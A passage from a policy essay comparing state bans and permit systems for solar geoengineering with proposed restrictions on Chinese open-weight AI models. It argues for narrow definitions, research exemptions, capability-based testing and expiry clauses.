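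Florida and Louisiana also gave up a useful power when they repealed their licensing systems. A licensing agency can refuse one project, allow another, and require measurements from both, while officials enforcing a blanket ban can only prosecute or do nothing.

State bans plausibly affect research, but the effect is hard to document. The Federation of American Scientists cites an SRM360 list of 14 outdoor experiments planned or carried out between 2008 and 2028, of which three have been completed. With so few experiments, three states could easily ban them without cancelling any. Harvard's flight and the Alameda project both stopped because of local opposition, with no state ban in force. Bans may still discourage scientists from proposing work in those states, but no one can count the proposals this prevents.

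The most disruptive emergency AI restriction of 2026 was the Commerce Department's June order on foreign access, which led Anthropic to switch off two closed American models. The order had nothing to do with open weights. Kimi K3 came out in July. If Congress banned the use of Chinese open models, startups and universities would probably be affected first.

### Making a hasty rule easier to correct

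Legislators often have to act before the evidence is complete, so they should expect to make mistakes. Defining the banned activity narrowly limits the harm from those mistakes. Idaho's measure against solar geoengineering left out cloud seeding after farmers and water managers had objected to broader proposals, and a committee approved it unanimously. However, the measure only petitioned Congress and did not itself ban anything.

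Hester and Segall propose a law requiring permits only for stratospheric releases above a certain size. Applicants would need insurance, a monitoring plan and a way to stop in an emergency, and the state would have to hold a public hearing. Indoor work would need no permit. Edward Parson, a legal scholar who has long studied rogue deployment, told SRM360's *Beyond the Ban* that the proposal addresses legitimate concerns without wasting money on "chasing after phantoms".

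The model bill leaves each state to set the threshold, which is the difficult part. If a state sets it at the point where a release could do substantial environmental harm, Make Sunsets will fall far below it and need no permit. That would be sensible if physical harm were the only concern, but it wouldn't satisfy people who object to anyone launching without consent. A threshold low enough to cover the firm would also cover more small experiments. The model bill also defines the activity as a release into the stratosphere above Texas, so a firm might avoid it by launching in Texas when the wind would carry the balloon over Louisiana before it burst.

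Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, with just under 60,000 people, has tried a simpler version. In the summer of 2026, the company Rainmaker surprised residents by seeding clouds near the town of Homer. The borough assembly responded in October with a short law that fines anyone who modifies the weather or climate without first disclosing the plan and getting permission. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), Segall presents this as a model for the world and cites evidence that Americans prefer research under strict oversight to a ban by eight to one. Segall co-wrote the permit proposal, so he is not a neutral judge, and nobody yet knows how the borough will decide an application. But Kenai's law shows that officials can respond to an unwelcome private experiment without making it a felony.

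Research exemptions matter for AI too. To find out whether an open model can help make a weapon, outside scientists have to download it, weaken its safeguards and test it. A ban on possessing Chinese models would stop this work unless it exempted researchers. The exemption would need conditions, such as the use of secure computers, so that a criminal couldn't qualify just by claiming to be a researcher.

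An AI rule should also describe the danger instead of the developer's nationality. EconoTimes lists two recent Chinese releases, Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion weights and Qwen3.8-27B with 27 billion. At one byte per weight, just holding K3 in memory would take about 35 H100 chips, while the Qwen model would fit on one. A ban on Chinese open models would treat both models the same and ignore an equally capable American model. A rule based on a test of dangerous abilities could treat all three according to their results, and officials could replace the test if it turned out to be bad.

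If a rule has an expiry date, its supporters have to defend it again once there is a record of how it has worked. Neither of Louisiana's acts has one, and few politicians would want to campaign for repeal when opponents could accuse them of legalising chemtrails. In Florida, a vote after three years would at least force legislators to explain why nobody had been caught under a felony law.

Expiry is riskier for rules on model weights. If a testing requirement lapsed for a month because Congress was deadlocked, a developer could publish a dangerous model then, and renewing the rule wouldn't undo the release. Congress could instead let outright bans expire but keep the testing requirement in force until it voted for repeal.
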